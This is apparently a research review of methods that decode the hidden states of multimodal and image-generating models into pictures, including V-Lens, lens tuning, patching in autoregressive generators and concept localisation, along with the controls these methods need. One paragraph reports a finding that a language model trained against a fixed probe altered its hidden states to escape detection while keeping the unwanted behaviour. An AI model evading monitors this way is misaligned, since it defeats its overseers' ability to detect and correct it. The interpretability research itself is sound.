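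At the last word of the description and the insertion layer, the V-Lens showed the object in 10 of 15 questions for BAGEL and Show-o2, 10 of 14 for SenseNova-U1 and 8 of 12 for HunyuanImage-3.0. These rates are much higher than those for the matched pairs, partly because only one picture has to be right. Word association may also raise them, since "webs" suggests a spider even without the question. Drawing that word alone for each of the 16 questions would show how much association contributes.

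The models differ in what happens after the description. In Show-o2, the last token before the answer is only a line break, but the object reappears there and then disappears within a few layers.

| Token in Show-o2 | Layer 20 | Layer 22 | Layer 24 | Layer 26 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of the description | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Question mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Last token before the answer | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
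| Object's name in an ordinary sentence | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

All counts are out of 15. The researchers chose the comparison between layers 24 and 27 in advance, and the 95% interval for the drop of 0.73 runs from 0.53 to 0.93. The last row shows that the V-Lens can still draw a named object at layer 27. The object also stays visible at the description and disappears only at the token where the model has to produce the answer.

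This fits the idea that the model replaces "elephant" with "Africa" just before writing the answer. In language models, *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that the answer to a two-step question is readable at the last token by the middle to upper layers. The V-Lens pictures show the object disappearing but not what replaces it, because the judges looked for the object and many of the answers, such as "eight", are hard to draw. The same rise and fall occurred when a sentence before the question named the object, which appeared in 11 of 14 cases at layer 24 and in none at layer 27, so the pattern doesn't depend on the model working out the object from the description.

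SenseNova-U1 showed the object in 13 of 14 questions at some later token, usually a formatting token around its empty reasoning section. BAGEL did so in 5 of 15 and HunyuanImage-3.0 in only 1 of 12. These counts use the best result across many tokens and layers for each question, so they overstate how informative a typical later token is.

When the researchers asked a model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated object, tokens with little meaning of their own also held the object. In Show-o2, 97 of the 105 successful readings came from the word "the". In HunyuanImage-3.0, 12 of 13 came from the final full stop. The object almost never appeared when the instruction was missing or named a different object. Researchers who read only nouns could miss such content.

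The researchers also tried to read the object's name from the same states as text, using the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Jacobian lens. At the last word of the description, the name was among the ten most likely words in at most 4 questions per model at the insertion layer. This is partly because these methods decode towards the next word, and the word after "animal" is probably "live". At later tokens in HunyuanImage-3.0, however, the logit lens found the name in 8 of 12 questions, while the pictures showed the object in only 1.

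### The autoregressive models

Liquid and Janus-Pro generate image tokens, which attend to the inserted state. The V-Lens formula and the drawing request are the same as for the diffusion-based models. In one example, the state of "bear" produces a picture of a polar bear when the question is where the white bear lives.

Liquid showed the object at the last word of the description in 11 of 13 questions at layer 6, in 12 at layer 8, and in 11 at every tested layer after that. From layer 22 on, it also showed the object at some later token in 10 or 11 questions. Unlike Show-o2, it rarely showed the object immediately before the answer (at most 4 questions).

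Janus-Pro answered only 6 of the 16 questions correctly, so its results are mostly anecdotal. For those 6 questions, the V-Lens showed the object in 4 cases at layer 8 and in at most 2 at any other layer. When objects were named directly, the V-Lens recovered 13 to 15 of 15 from layer 4 to layer 20, so the difficulty with drawing objects seems specific to those the model has to infer.

### Colours from a second token

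Braun and colleagues also tested whether a noun's hidden state includes the object's colour or pattern. They used the request "a photo of a plain thing" and copied one state into "plain" and another into "thing", without rescaling. Each test pair had the same object with two different colours or patterns, and both pictures had to be right. When the source phrase named a coloured or patterned object directly, as in "a red car", the two states together gave correct pictures in all 29 held-out pairs across four models. The noun's state alone did so in only 1 of 29.

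This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the token "dog" in "a green dog" holds no visual information about green. But it is also possible that the state contains the colour and the image generator fails to draw it. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) reports that when a state encoded purple broccoli, language models described the broccoli as green, because their learned association between broccoli and green overrode the state. An image generator could default to usual colours in the same way.

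Pronouns were harder to decode. In texts like "The car was painted bright red. Later I looked at it", the states of "red" and "it" together gave correct pictures in 5 of 8 held-out pairs for Show-o2, 3 of 7 for HunyuanImage-3.0, 1 of 7 for SenseNova-U1 and none of 7 for BAGEL. The state of "it" alone never gave a correct picture. The researchers did not establish reliable readings of numbers or relations, so the V-Lens can't yet show when counts or positions become readable.

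### Training through the lens

The difficulty with pronouns led to a training method called lens tuning. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it," "it" means the sandwich, but it would mean the candle if the verb were "lit". Without training, the V-Lens showed both referents correctly in 16 of 20 pairs of texts like these for Show-o2, 4 for SenseNova-U1 and none for BAGEL or HunyuanImage-3.0. But BAGEL could name the referent in 78% of a larger set of texts, so the information must have been somewhere in the model.

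Lens tuning trains the state of "it" to produce the right picture. It starts from a picture $z_0$ of the referent that the model drew earlier, and adds noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy version $z_t$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f(z_t, t, c(h_\theta)) - (\epsilon - z_0)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the frozen denoiser and $c(h_\theta)$ is the drawing request with the pronoun's state in place of "thing". This is the usual flow-matching loss, but the only trainable weights are small adapters $\theta$ in the text layers before the insertion layer. To reduce the loss, these layers have to give "it" a state from which the denoiser can draw the sandwich.

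On new texts, the share of pairs with both pictures correct rose from 2% to 86% in BAGEL, from 11% to 94% in SenseNova-U1 and from 6% to 86% in HunyuanImage-3.0. The success rate was 92–99% for new nouns and sentence forms, and 70–84% for new verbs, so the adapters must have learned something general about reference, not just a list of nouns.

The researchers also trained the same adapters in three other ways. Text training used the referent's name as the target answer. Ordinary drawing used the same pictures but added "A photo of it" to the full text. Word-state training used no pictures and made the state of "it" similar to the state of the referent's noun.

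| Training | V-Lens pairs correct (BAGEL / SenseNova-U1) | Ordinary drawing pairs correct | Referent named correctly in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 11% | 1% / 8% | 78% / 83% |
| Text | 2% / 16% | 2% / 5% | 97% / 97% |
| Ordinary drawing | 6% / 44% | 85% / 94% | 78% / 95% |
| Word state | 68% / 85% | 6% / 10% | 54% / 5% |
| Lens tuning | 86% / 94% | 9% / 15% | 74% / 92% |

Either the picture or the answer can be correct when the other is wrong. After text training, the models almost always named the referent correctly, but the V-Lens still rarely showed it. After word-state training, SenseNova-U1 gave correct pictures for 85% of pairs but named the referent in only 5% of texts, although it still answered 96% of general factual questions correctly.

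### Effects on text answers

Lens tuning had a clearer effect on answers about an object's changing state. Braun and colleagues wrote 80 short stories, such as one in which a slice of bread goes into a toaster and one in which it stays in its bag. They asked the model whether the bread was now white or brown, and trained the state of "bread" in the question with pictures of the right colour. Each question appeared with the options in both orders, and the model had to answer both versions correctly to score, so always choosing the first option would score zero.

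| Model | Before training | Trained on wrong pictures | Trained on right pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | 36.3% | 34.6% | 49.6% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 40.0% | 47.5% | 50.8% |

In Show-o2, only the right pictures helped, so their content seems to matter. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the wrong pictures gave most of the gain, which suggests a more general effect of training. Show-o2's improvement also varied widely across the three training runs, from 29 correct stories before training to 33, 38 and 48 after. All these scores come from the stories used in training, so they don't show that the models would do better on new ones.

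On another 56 stories, the researchers replaced the subject word's hidden state at every layer of the original Show-o2 with the state from a tuned version, and let the original model compute everything else. Correct answers rose from 41 to 47, 47 and 49 with states from the three tuned versions. The transfer reproduced 21% to 39% of the gain in the model's preference for the right answer. Some of the improvement is therefore in the subject's states and doesn't require the tuned weights elsewhere.

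It is less clear that the improvement comes from what the pictures show. Replacing only the state that enters layer 27 changed the preference by no more than 0.01 and left 40 correct answers. Layer 27 is Show-o2's insertion layer, and the pictures of the trained stories came from that layer. The pictured state therefore had almost no effect on the answer by itself, probably because so little computation remains for other tokens to use it. The effect must come mainly from the subject's states at earlier layers. The experiment also didn't include a transfer from a model trained on wrong pictures, which would have helped separate the effect of the pictured content from other effects of training.

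### Using a lens for training and measurement

A high V-Lens score after lens tuning partly measures how well the training worked, since the lens was the training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a language model trained against a fixed probe changed its hidden states so that the probe no longer detected the unwanted behaviour, but kept the behaviour. Lens tuning trains for a correct reading instead of against an unwanted one, but it could similarly change how a state looks through the lens without changing how the model uses it.

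*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) checked for this problem with probes kept out of training and with new probes trained afterwards. The closest equivalent for lens tuning is the ordinary drawing test, in which the model draws "it" from the full text. Success on that test rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points, compared with more than 80 on the V-Lens, so most of the gain is specific to the route used in training.

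A recognisable picture can also leave out much of what a state holds. In *Pixel Auto-Encoder*, Furuichi and Tan (2026) trained a language model to pass its hidden states through small pictures that resembled preset images of concepts. In the clearest pictures, randomly changing 1% of the pixels reduced the similarity to the target image only from 0.898 to 0.880, but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 41 to 84. The later layers relied on details that a person would not notice. The visible content also had some influence. When the researchers replaced a whole picture with one of another concept, the new concept's word was among the ten most likely next words in 37 of 72 trials.

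The tuned V-Lens still measures whether the adapted layers can work out a referent, because its pictures are correct for nouns and verbs that were not in the training texts. It can't show that the original model already encoded the referent in its state at "it". One could test that by training a probe on the original model's states at the pronoun and checking it on new nouns. If the probe succeeded where the untuned V-Lens failed, tuning would have made existing information drawable. If a probe succeeded only on the tuned model, the adapters probably added the information.

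## Locating content in autoregressive image generators

Decoding the codes that an autoregressive generator has produced so far gives a partial picture. This picture is sharper than an early clean-image estimate, but it leaves out everything not yet generated. To find out when the remaining content is determined, researchers have mostly changed the codes, hidden states or prompt partway through generation and compared the finished pictures.

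### Decoding an unfinished sequence

The image decoder takes a full grid of codebook vectors. Raster models such as LlamaGen fill this grid row by row, as *LANTERN++* (2025) describes, so anyone decoding an unfinished sequence has to put something in the empty positions.

The simplest choice is to repeat one neutral code and then crop the picture to show only what the model has generated. Patches next to the boundary may still be distorted, because image decoders generally mix information from neighbouring positions.

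Alternatively, the model can complete the picture. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) decodes partial sequences so that a scoring model can choose which candidates to continue. The early tokens of an ordinary grid carry little information about the content, so in one version the generator writes some extra tokens before each scoring and discards them afterwards.

Completions could also measure how settled a property is. One would keep the first $K$ tokens, complete the picture 20 times with different seeds, and count how many completions show the property. If a door were still equally likely to be red or blue, about half the completions would show each colour, whereas a clean-image estimate would show purple. The share at $K=0$ is the baseline. For the prompt "a red dog", the baseline for red will already be high, so the method is most informative about details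 that the prompt leaves open.

### Decoding a next-scale model partway through

In a next-scale model, the picture at scale $s$ comes from the sum of all the maps so far:

$$f_s = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \mathrm{upsample}\big(\mathrm{lookup}(r_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{lookup}$ turns the codes in map $r_i$ into vectors, and $\mathrm{upsample}$ enlarges the map to full size. *A Training-Free Style-aligned Image Generation with Scale-wise Autoregressive Model* (2025) explains that Infinity already computes this sum, using bilinear interpolation, as the input for the next scale. A researcher only has to save and decode it.

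Published formulas for the intermediate picture can mislead. *Inference-Time Scaling for Visual AutoRegressive modeling by Searching Representative Samples* (2026) writes the picture at scale $k$ as $D(r_k)$, the decoder applied to one map, which taken literally would show only the latest correction. A correct procedure should reproduce the finished image at the last scale, which is quick to check.

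The early pictures are poor predictors of the finished picture's quality. *TTS-VAR* (2025) scored the decoded pictures of several candidates at each scale of Infinity and checked whether the best candidate at that scale was also the best at the end (scale 12). At early scales it rarely was, and the scores became useful only from about scale 6. Either the final quality was not yet determined at the early scales, or the scoring model couldn't judge such coarse pictures. Completing each candidate several times from the same early maps would show which explanation is right.

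### A logit lens for image tokens

Decoded tokens show what the model has written, not what a middle layer was about to write. The counterpart of the logit lens would show that, in four steps:

1. Generate an image and record the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ for every image position $t$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation and its output head for image tokens, $W_{\text{img}}$.
3. At each position, take the code with the highest score.
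4. Arrange the codes in the grid and decode them.

The prediction for the next position is therefore

$$\hat x_{t+1} = \arg\max_k \big[\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell,t})\,W_{\text{img}}\big]_k.$$

No published study is known to decode middle layers into pixels this way as of October 2026. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses the same method on a language model, and also tests passing the state through the model's last two transformer blocks before decoding it. That variant might help with images too, but the problems below are predicted rather than observed.

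The most serious problem is that the lens could return its own input. *iFSQ* (2026) found that LlamaGen's layers shift from encoding the current token to predicting the next one only in the middle-to-late part of the network. If the output head can decode the current token from an early layer, the lens will produce the finished image shifted by one patch, as if layer 2 already held the whole picture. Comparing each decoded code with both the current and the next token would reveal this error.

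Even a real prediction would be easy to overrate, because the model receives the true preceding tokens at every position. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a layer that only continued the colour of adjacent patches could give a recognisable picture. A stricter test would feed the lens's own codes back in as the next inputs, though errors would then build up along the sequence.

Next-scale models suit the lens better, because the model hasn't yet received any tokens of the map it is predicting. The picture from the earlier maps alone may already show most of the content, so it should appear beside the lens picture. For Infinity, the lens would also have to choose the likelier value of each bit instead of ranking codes, because each token consists of several bits with separate two-way scores (*ScaleErasure*, 2026).

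### Probing different positions

Probes do not use the output head. In *Understand Before You Generate*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to identify an image's class from the intermediate states of LlamaGen-B, a small raster model trained on ImageNet classes. They read layer 6 at eight evenly spaced positions among the 256 image tokens. The model normally receives the class as an input, so they replaced that input with an empty value to prevent the probes from picking up the label from it.

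Accuracy was extremely low at the first positions, rose as the model received more of the image, and fell again after token 192, the end of the twelfth of 16 rows. Yue and colleagues conclude that the model fails to maintain the information it has built up about the image. The decline could also occur because the bottom rows often contain grass or floor, and predicting the next patch of grass requires little information about the breed of the dog above it. That information may still be available in the states of earlier tokens, which later positions can attend to. Training a probe on all the states so far, instead of one, would show whether any information is lost.

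The choice of layer also matters. *iFSQ* compared LlamaGen's hidden states with those of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and found that their similarity rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers. A curve from layer 6 alone may therefore miss some of what the network represents.

### Readable but hard to steer

*LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) compares what can be read from the states of image tokens with what can be changed through them. Its main model is Janus-Pro-7B, which generates 576 image tokens in a 24 × 24 grid. *The Elephant in the Question* instead used text states to produce its V-Lens pictures from Liquid and Janus-Pro.

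A linear probe identified an object's colour from these states with 67.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten colours. Of the 256 features in a sparse autoencoder, 148 each responded to one colour. Huang then added the probe's direction for a colour to the states of the prefix, the first few image tokens, while the prompt asked for a different colour. This overrode the prompt in 26.7% of trials, about as often as a random direction did. Adding the same direction at every image position overrode the prompt in nearly all trials.

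Huang calls this a gap between readability and steerability. The result is clear evidence that a good probe doesn't guarantee control, but the two numbers may come from different states. The paper doesn't report probe accuracy by position. If the probe mostly used states from the middle of the object, colour might be neither readable nor steerable in the prefix, and the gap would come from comparing different positions. Training a separate probe on the prefix would settle this.

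### Patching between paired prompts

To find where each property can still change, Huang copied hidden states between two runs:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car".
2. Generate an image from each, keeping only pairs in which both images show the requested property.
3. Run one prompt again (the receiver), and replace its image-token states at one layer, over a chosen window of positions, with those from the other run (the donor).
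4. Let the model finish and check whether the image now has the donor's property.

The "causal support" of that window is the share of pairs that change, or flip. CLIP identified colour, size and material, and an object detector identified count and position. A colour flip counted only if the new picture still resembled the original, because a solid red frame would otherwise pass as a red car.

The table shows how many tokens Huang had to patch, starting from the first, before half the pairs flipped. Brackets give 95% intervals.

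| Property | Janus-Pro (of 576 tokens) | Pairs | LlamaGen-XL (of 256 tokens) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 48 (24–352) | 8 | 80 (24–128) | 20 |
| Position | 84 (72–168) | 3 | 16 (16–32) | 34 |
| Size | 163 (128–327) | 12 | 48 (16–128) | 52 |
| Colour | 186 (156–220) | 11 | 64 (48–96) | 40 |
| Presence of an object | 216 (130–456) | 11 | 192 (160–192) | 64 |
| Material | 232 (184–402) | 9 | 128 (80–128) | 42 |
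| Action | 384 (312–439) | 10 | not tested | |

Huang concludes that structure (count and position) settles early and appearance (colour, size and material) later. The evidence is best for position settling before colour. This order holds in both models and in Lumina-mGPT 2.0, where position reached 50% after a third of the 9,216 tokens and colour after half, with 18 pairs each. In LlamaGen-XL, the intervals for position and colour don't overlap.

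The timing for count is much less certain. Its Janus-Pro interval covers more than half the sequence, and in a second check with only four pairs, count flipped after 120 tokens instead of 48. In LlamaGen-XL, count flipped slightly later than colour. Whether an object is present is also structural, yet it settled late in both models.

LlamaGen-XL rarely drew the requested arrangements or counts, so only 34 of 450 position pairs and 20 of 450 count pairs qualified. The results therefore cover only prompts that the model drew correctly.

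### Why every layer worked

Copying the whole sequence changed the colour at all six layers tested (0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 29), while copying only the first 11 or 64 tokens almost never changed it at any of them. Huang takes this to mean that control depends on position in the sequence, not depth.

Success at every layer doesn't show at which layer the model determines that the car should be red. Replacing every image-token state at any single layer discards nearly everything the receiver has computed about its picture up to that layer, and the remaining layers continue from the donor's states, so the donor's colour should appear whichever layer is chosen.

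Most of the detailed measurements used layer 0, where the state at each position is probably still close to the token the model has just generated. Patching there may amount to giving the model part of the donor's picture. In LlamaGen-XL, Huang patched the input to the output head, which makes the model generate the donor's tokens directly. If patching works this way, the measurements would show how much of a blue car's picture has to be in place before a model with the prompt "a red car" finishes it in blue. Copying tokens instead of hidden states would be a much simpler way to test this.

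A control with the wrong donor shows that the content matters. Over the full sequence, states from a pair that differed in colour flipped the colour in 23 of 24 cases, while states from a pair that differed in size flipped it in 5 of 24. Size flipped in 10 of 22 cases with the wrong donor and 17 with the right one, which Huang attributes to CLIP being unreliable for judging size.

### Late colours or low objects?

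Janus-Pro generates the image from top to bottom, so an object's position could explain much of the delay. The first 186 tokens fill nearly eight rows. If the car begins in the sixth row, a patch covering those tokens copies its blue roof, and the model may simply continue the same car downwards.

Huang tested this by placing eight objects at the top, centre or bottom of the frame and patching only four rows at a time.

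| Rows patched | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 | 17–20 | 21–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a changed colour | 5% | 37% | 32% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out one band while patching the rest caused only a small drop, of at most 13 percentage points. But the band that mattered most moved down when the object moved from the top to the centre. Huang argues that the order of writing can't explain the results, because the last rows would then have the strongest effect.

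That argument rules out only one version of the explanation. If patches work by repainting part of the object, their effect should be strongest wherever the object is, which fits the downward shift well. The zeros at the bottom are harder to explain, since the object was there in about a third of the test conditions. The upper part of the object may already have fixed its colour by the time the model reached those rows. The point at which colour settles, here after 186 tokens, therefore depends on where the object is, and should come sooner for a car at the top of the frame.

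Another test compared windows of equal size. Moving the patch from the first 144 tokens to the next 144 raised the flip rate for colour and size from 29% to 58% and lowered it for count and position from 62% to 52%. These changes differ by 39 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 78. With only 10 to 12 pairs per property, the size of the effect is almost unknown, though its direction is probably right.

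The window chosen for colour also worked on 38 new objects, flipping 34.2% of them, while a late window of the same length flipped none. However, the first tokens flipped 26.3% and a randomly placed window flipped 21.1%. Neither result differed significantly from that of the chosen window, so this test establishes only that late patches fail.

### Repairing pictures in the chosen window

If the measured windows are right, they should also be the best places to repair a faulty picture. Huang's repair method, also called LOCUS, identifies which property is wrong and adjusts image-token states in the window for that property, using reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1's scores as the reward. Every method in the table changed 16 positions. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures on GenEval++, which has 40 prompts in each of seven categories.

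| Positions adjusted | Colour prompts | Count prompts | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 30.0 | 24.6 |
| First tokens | 47.5 | 57.5 | 43.6 |
| Middle of the sequence | 47.5 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| Late in the sequence | 40.0 | 25.0 | 23.2 |
| Random window | 62.5 | 47.5 | 40.7 |
| Window for the failed property | 57.5 | 67.5 | 46.8 |

The results for count fit the theory well. Adjusting the first tokens nearly doubled the score, while adjusting the middle or the end lowered it slightly. For colour, adjusting the middle window should have worked better than adjusting the first tokens, but the two scored the same, and adjusting a random window scored highest. With 40 prompts, each picture changes the score by 2.5 points, so these differences are small.

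Overall, choosing the window by property repaired 55 prompts that adjusting the first tokens didn't, but failed on 46 that adjusting the first tokens repaired. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also judged the final pictures, but with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, the overall ranking was the same and the lead over adjusting the first tokens was slightly larger (4.1 points instead of 3.2).

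### Overall tone and the colour of an object

In another experiment, colour seems to be set much earlier. Xiang and Fan (2025), in *Make It Efficient*, generated images from one prompt with different random seeds but kept the first 5% of tokens the same. The images had very similar styles and colour tones. Their other text-to-image tests used 1,024-token images, in which 5% is about 51 tokens, or just over a row and a half.

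The two findings are compatible because a picture's overall tone can differ from the colour of an object in it. In one of Huang's images, where only the first tokens came from the run with a different colour, the background took on a tint of that colour while the object kept the colour in the prompt. Likewise, in LlamaGen-XL, the first 16 tokens (6% of the sequence) changed the object's colour in only 7% of pairs. Xiang and Fan also used LlamaGen, so a difference between model families is unlikely to fully explain the two findings.

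The prompt may matter as much as the kind of colour. Xiang and Fan kept the prompt constant and let the tone vary, so nothing in the later run opposed the tone of the first tokens. In Huang's pairs, the word "red" stayed in the prompt and could influence every new token. Huang suggests that the model attends to this word again as it generates each part of the object, but did not measure attention. Yue and colleagues provide some indirect support, having found that attention in LlamaGen-B went mainly to neighbouring tokens and the initial conditioning token, which in that model represents the class.

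Two experiments would separate these explanations. One would keep the first 5% of the tokens for the prompt "a car", which names no colour, and check whether the cars' colours match across seeds. The other would patch the first tokens between "a photo in warm tones" and "a photo in cold tones". If the prompt keeps a property fixed, the cars' colours should match more often than usual and the patch should have little effect on the tones.

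Xiang and Fan also offer only example images as evidence. Pictures from the same prompt often resemble each other anyway, so judging the effect of the shared tokens requires knowing how similar the pictures' tones are without them.

### Where a concept enters a next-scale model

The order of writing is less of a problem in next-scale models. Jiang and colleagues developed a method called LoCo to find the layers, scales and positions at which such a model draws on a concept in the prompt. For position $p$ at layer $\ell$ and scale $s$, the score is

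$$\mathrm{Score}_{\ell,s,p} = \left\lVert \Big[\sum_{j\in I} a^{1}_{p,j}\,v^{1}_{j};\ \dots;\ \sum_{j\in I} a^{H}_{p,j}\,v^{H}_{j}\Big] \right\rVert_2.$$

The set $I$ contains the concept's tokens, such as those of "The Batman". For each of the $H$ attention heads, $a^{h}_{p,j}$ is the attention weight from position $p$ to token $j$, and $v^{h}_{j}$ is the vector that token $j$ supplies. The score is therefore the size of the contribution that position $p$ receives from the concept's tokens. Jiang and colleagues averaged it over many prompts that place the same concept in different scenes.

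The experiments used two image models, Infinity and HunyuanImage-3.0. Infinity generated 512 × 512 images in ten scales. Sources disagree about HunyuanImage-3.0's architecture, so the Infinity results are a safer basis for conclusions about scales.

According to the paper, 94.7% of the targeted concept signal occurs within the first two scales, when a decoded picture can show little more than patches of colour. The paper doesn't define this percentage, which may be weighted by the size of the scores. It can't be a plain share of the selected positions, because the method selects many more positions than the handful in the first two maps.

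A high score at the first scale is also unsurprising, because no earlier map exists and nearly everything specific to the picture has to come from the prompt. The text dominated the first step in FLUX.1 in much the same way. Scoring an ordinary word in the same prompts, such as "forest", would show whether anything about the early scales is specific to the concept.

### Suppressing the concept

To test whether the high-scoring positions matter, Jiang and colleagues replaced the text input at the top 5% of positions with that of a neutral prompt. For example, "a person walking in a snowy forest" replaced "The Batman walking in a snowy forest". The table shows average CLIP scores over 500 prompts for how well the pictures matched the concept and the background.

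| Positions with neutral text | Match with the concept | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The score evidently identifies positions through which the concept reaches the picture. It's odd that changing random positions damaged the background so much, since the neutral text describes the same background, and the paper doesn't explain this. Replacing the text at every position in only the first two scales would test the claim about scales more directly.

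A related result counts against that claim. The researchers fine-tuned the model to forget nudity, then counted the detections that remained on the test prompts. There were 159 when they chose which parts to update by scale alone, 96 when they chose by layer alone, and 75 when they used all three coordinates. If nearly all of the concept entered at two scales, choosing by scale should have worked better.

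Suppression without any training clearly reduced image quality. The researchers measured quality on 10,000 ordinary captions with FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images.

| Infinity-8B | Nudity detections | FID | Violence detections | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 211 | 29.32 | 1,282 | 29.32 |
| Neutral text at the top 5% | 55 | 52.42 | 251 | 46.24 |
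| Fine-tuned at the top 5% | 75 | 29.90 | 306 | 30.12 |

The background ratings in the previous table do not show this damage. Positions that matter for nudity presumably also help to draw people in general, so ordinary pictures get worse when those positions receive the wrong text. Fine-tuning largely avoids this damage, but it changes the model's weights, so it provides less evidence about how the original model works.

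### When a new prompt comes too late

Replacing the prompt during generation shows more directly which scale determines which property. *ATLAS* (2026) did this with ten pairs of prompts for each property, keeping the maps already generated and using the new prompt for the rest. For colour and texture, the finished image was closer to the original prompt's picture when at least the first three maps came from the original prompt. For object identity, at least the first five had to come from it.

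Colour therefore settled before identity, although Yamamoto and colleagues' reader for a diffusion model improved late on both. Colour may have settled first because a coarse map can hold a red area before it can hold the outline of a dog. But the comparison only shows which of two pictures the result resembles more, and a large area of colour may affect that resemblance more than a change of animal does.

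Other experiments also find that much is settled early, but not in such a clear order. *A Training-Free Style-Personalization via SVD-Based Feature Decomposition* (2025) replaced the prompt at a single one of Infinity's 12 steps and found that step 2 was especially important for both content and style. *Kingfisher* (2026) decoded partial sums of Infinity's maps and assigned different prompts to different ranges of scales. It concluded that the early scales mix an object's identity, shape and colour with the background, lighting and style. *Inference-Time Scaling for Visual AutoRegressive modeling by Searching Representative Samples* changed the random numbers at one scale at a time in a ten-scale VAR model. The layout changed a great deal when the second scale's numbers were changed, and noticeably less when the third's were.

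The scale at which a picture stabilises also depends on what it shows. *ToProVAR* (2026) found that in Infinity, a simple subject such as the letter "W" stabilised at an earlier scale than an elaborate "cyber fox". Studies that compare colours with identities, or common animals with rare ones, should therefore use subjects of similar visual complexity.

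## Testing whether a decoded picture shows what the model uses

A claim such as "the colour forms at layer 12" depends on the reader, the judge, the required success rate and which prompts the researcher counts. Even if the measurement is sound, the researcher needs an intervention to show that the generator uses the colour.

### Thresholds and dropped prompts

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher decodes six layers of a text encoder for 100 prompts like "a red dog and a white cat", with ten seeds per prompt. For 60 of the prompts, every picture from the last layer is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures.

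| Prompts | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 that succeed at the last layer | 10 | 35 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| 40 that often fail there | 5 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| All 100 | 8 | 27 | 43 | 54 | 61 | 68 |

If the researcher keeps only the successful prompts and requires 50% of seeds to be correct, the first readable layer is layer 12. With an 80% requirement, it is layer 20. With all 100 prompts, the first readable layer is layer 16 under the 50% requirement, and no layer meets the 80% requirement.

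Real measurements vary just as much. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) studied a diffusion model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. He paused generation at various noise levels and restarted it many times with fresh noise. For each pair of classes, such as cat and deer, he measured how often a restart ended in the other class. He treated a pair as decided once that rate stayed below a threshold.

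| Threshold | Noise level at which vehicle or animal is decided | Noise level at which two animals are decided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 1.52 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 3.02 | 1.8 |

Higher noise levels occur earlier in generation. Loosening the threshold from 5% to 20% moves the decision between two animals by a factor of 3.5, which is more than the gap between coarse and fine decisions at any one threshold. The coarse decision still comes first in every row, so claims about order are safer than claims about a particular layer or step.

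Dropping prompts can change the shape of a curve as well as its position. Toker and colleagues kept only prompts for which all four last-layer pictures were correct, so their curves must end at 100%, and this can create a late rise. Suppose the layers of a text encoder after layer 16 bring no improvement, and every picture from layer 16 on has an independent 80% chance of being correct. About 41% of prompts ($0.8^4$) will pass the filter. For these prompts, the curve stays at 80% for layers 16 and 20, then jumps to 100% at layer 24. Choosing the prompts with one set of seeds and drawing the curve with another would remove the jump.

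The filter also removes prompts whose content appears in a middle layer but is missing at the end, so the remaining curves make the process look steadier than it is.

### When the generator fills in what the state lacks

A strong image generator draws something plausible from almost any input. If a hidden state encodes only "four-legged animal", the generator may still produce a brown dog on grass, and a judge will record a dog. The decoded picture then shows details the generator tends to add as well as the contents of the state.

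The clearest demonstration comes from research that uses brain scans to reconstruct what people see. These methods translate brain activity into inputs for a pretrained image generator. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) shuffled the test data separately for each voxel (a small volume of the brain), which destroyed the information about which picture the person had seen. They still got convincing reconstructions by generating five images and keeping the best one, a selection rule from an earlier study. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked very different.

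Several controls can reveal this problem in a study of image generators:

- Draw the bare word, without its context. This catches content that comes from the word's usual associations.
- Shuffle the states, so that the generator receives one from a different prompt. This shows how often it draws a dog anyway. A state from another prompt about a dog is a stricter control, because it also catches details that the generator adds to most dogs.
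- Swap the labels of paired prompts and score the pictures again. If the score stays the same, the pictures don't depend on the difference between the prompts.
- Use several seeds and count every picture. This catches lucky successes, though a generator's habits will appear with every seed.

*The Elephant in the Question* tested the V-Lens with the bare word, swapped labels and three seeds, while Yamamoto and colleagues tested their activation oracle with shuffled states. In brain decoding, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose a comparison within the same category in *Seeing Without Seeing*, similar to using the state from another dog prompt, but they have not yet validated the measure. They also checked ten studies against their list of ten reporting items, and none of the studies reported every item in a form readers could fully check.

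A control is most useful when its score appears next to the main one. Let $s$ be the success rate with the real state and $s_0$ the rate with a shuffled one. The share of the possible improvement that the real state achieves is

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the pictures decoded from "a yellow banana" states show yellow bananas, and 76% of those decoded from other banana prompts do too. The result is 0.17. For "a blue banana", rates of 40% and 2% give 0.39. The blue banana is better evidence that colour can be read from the states, despite its lower success rate.

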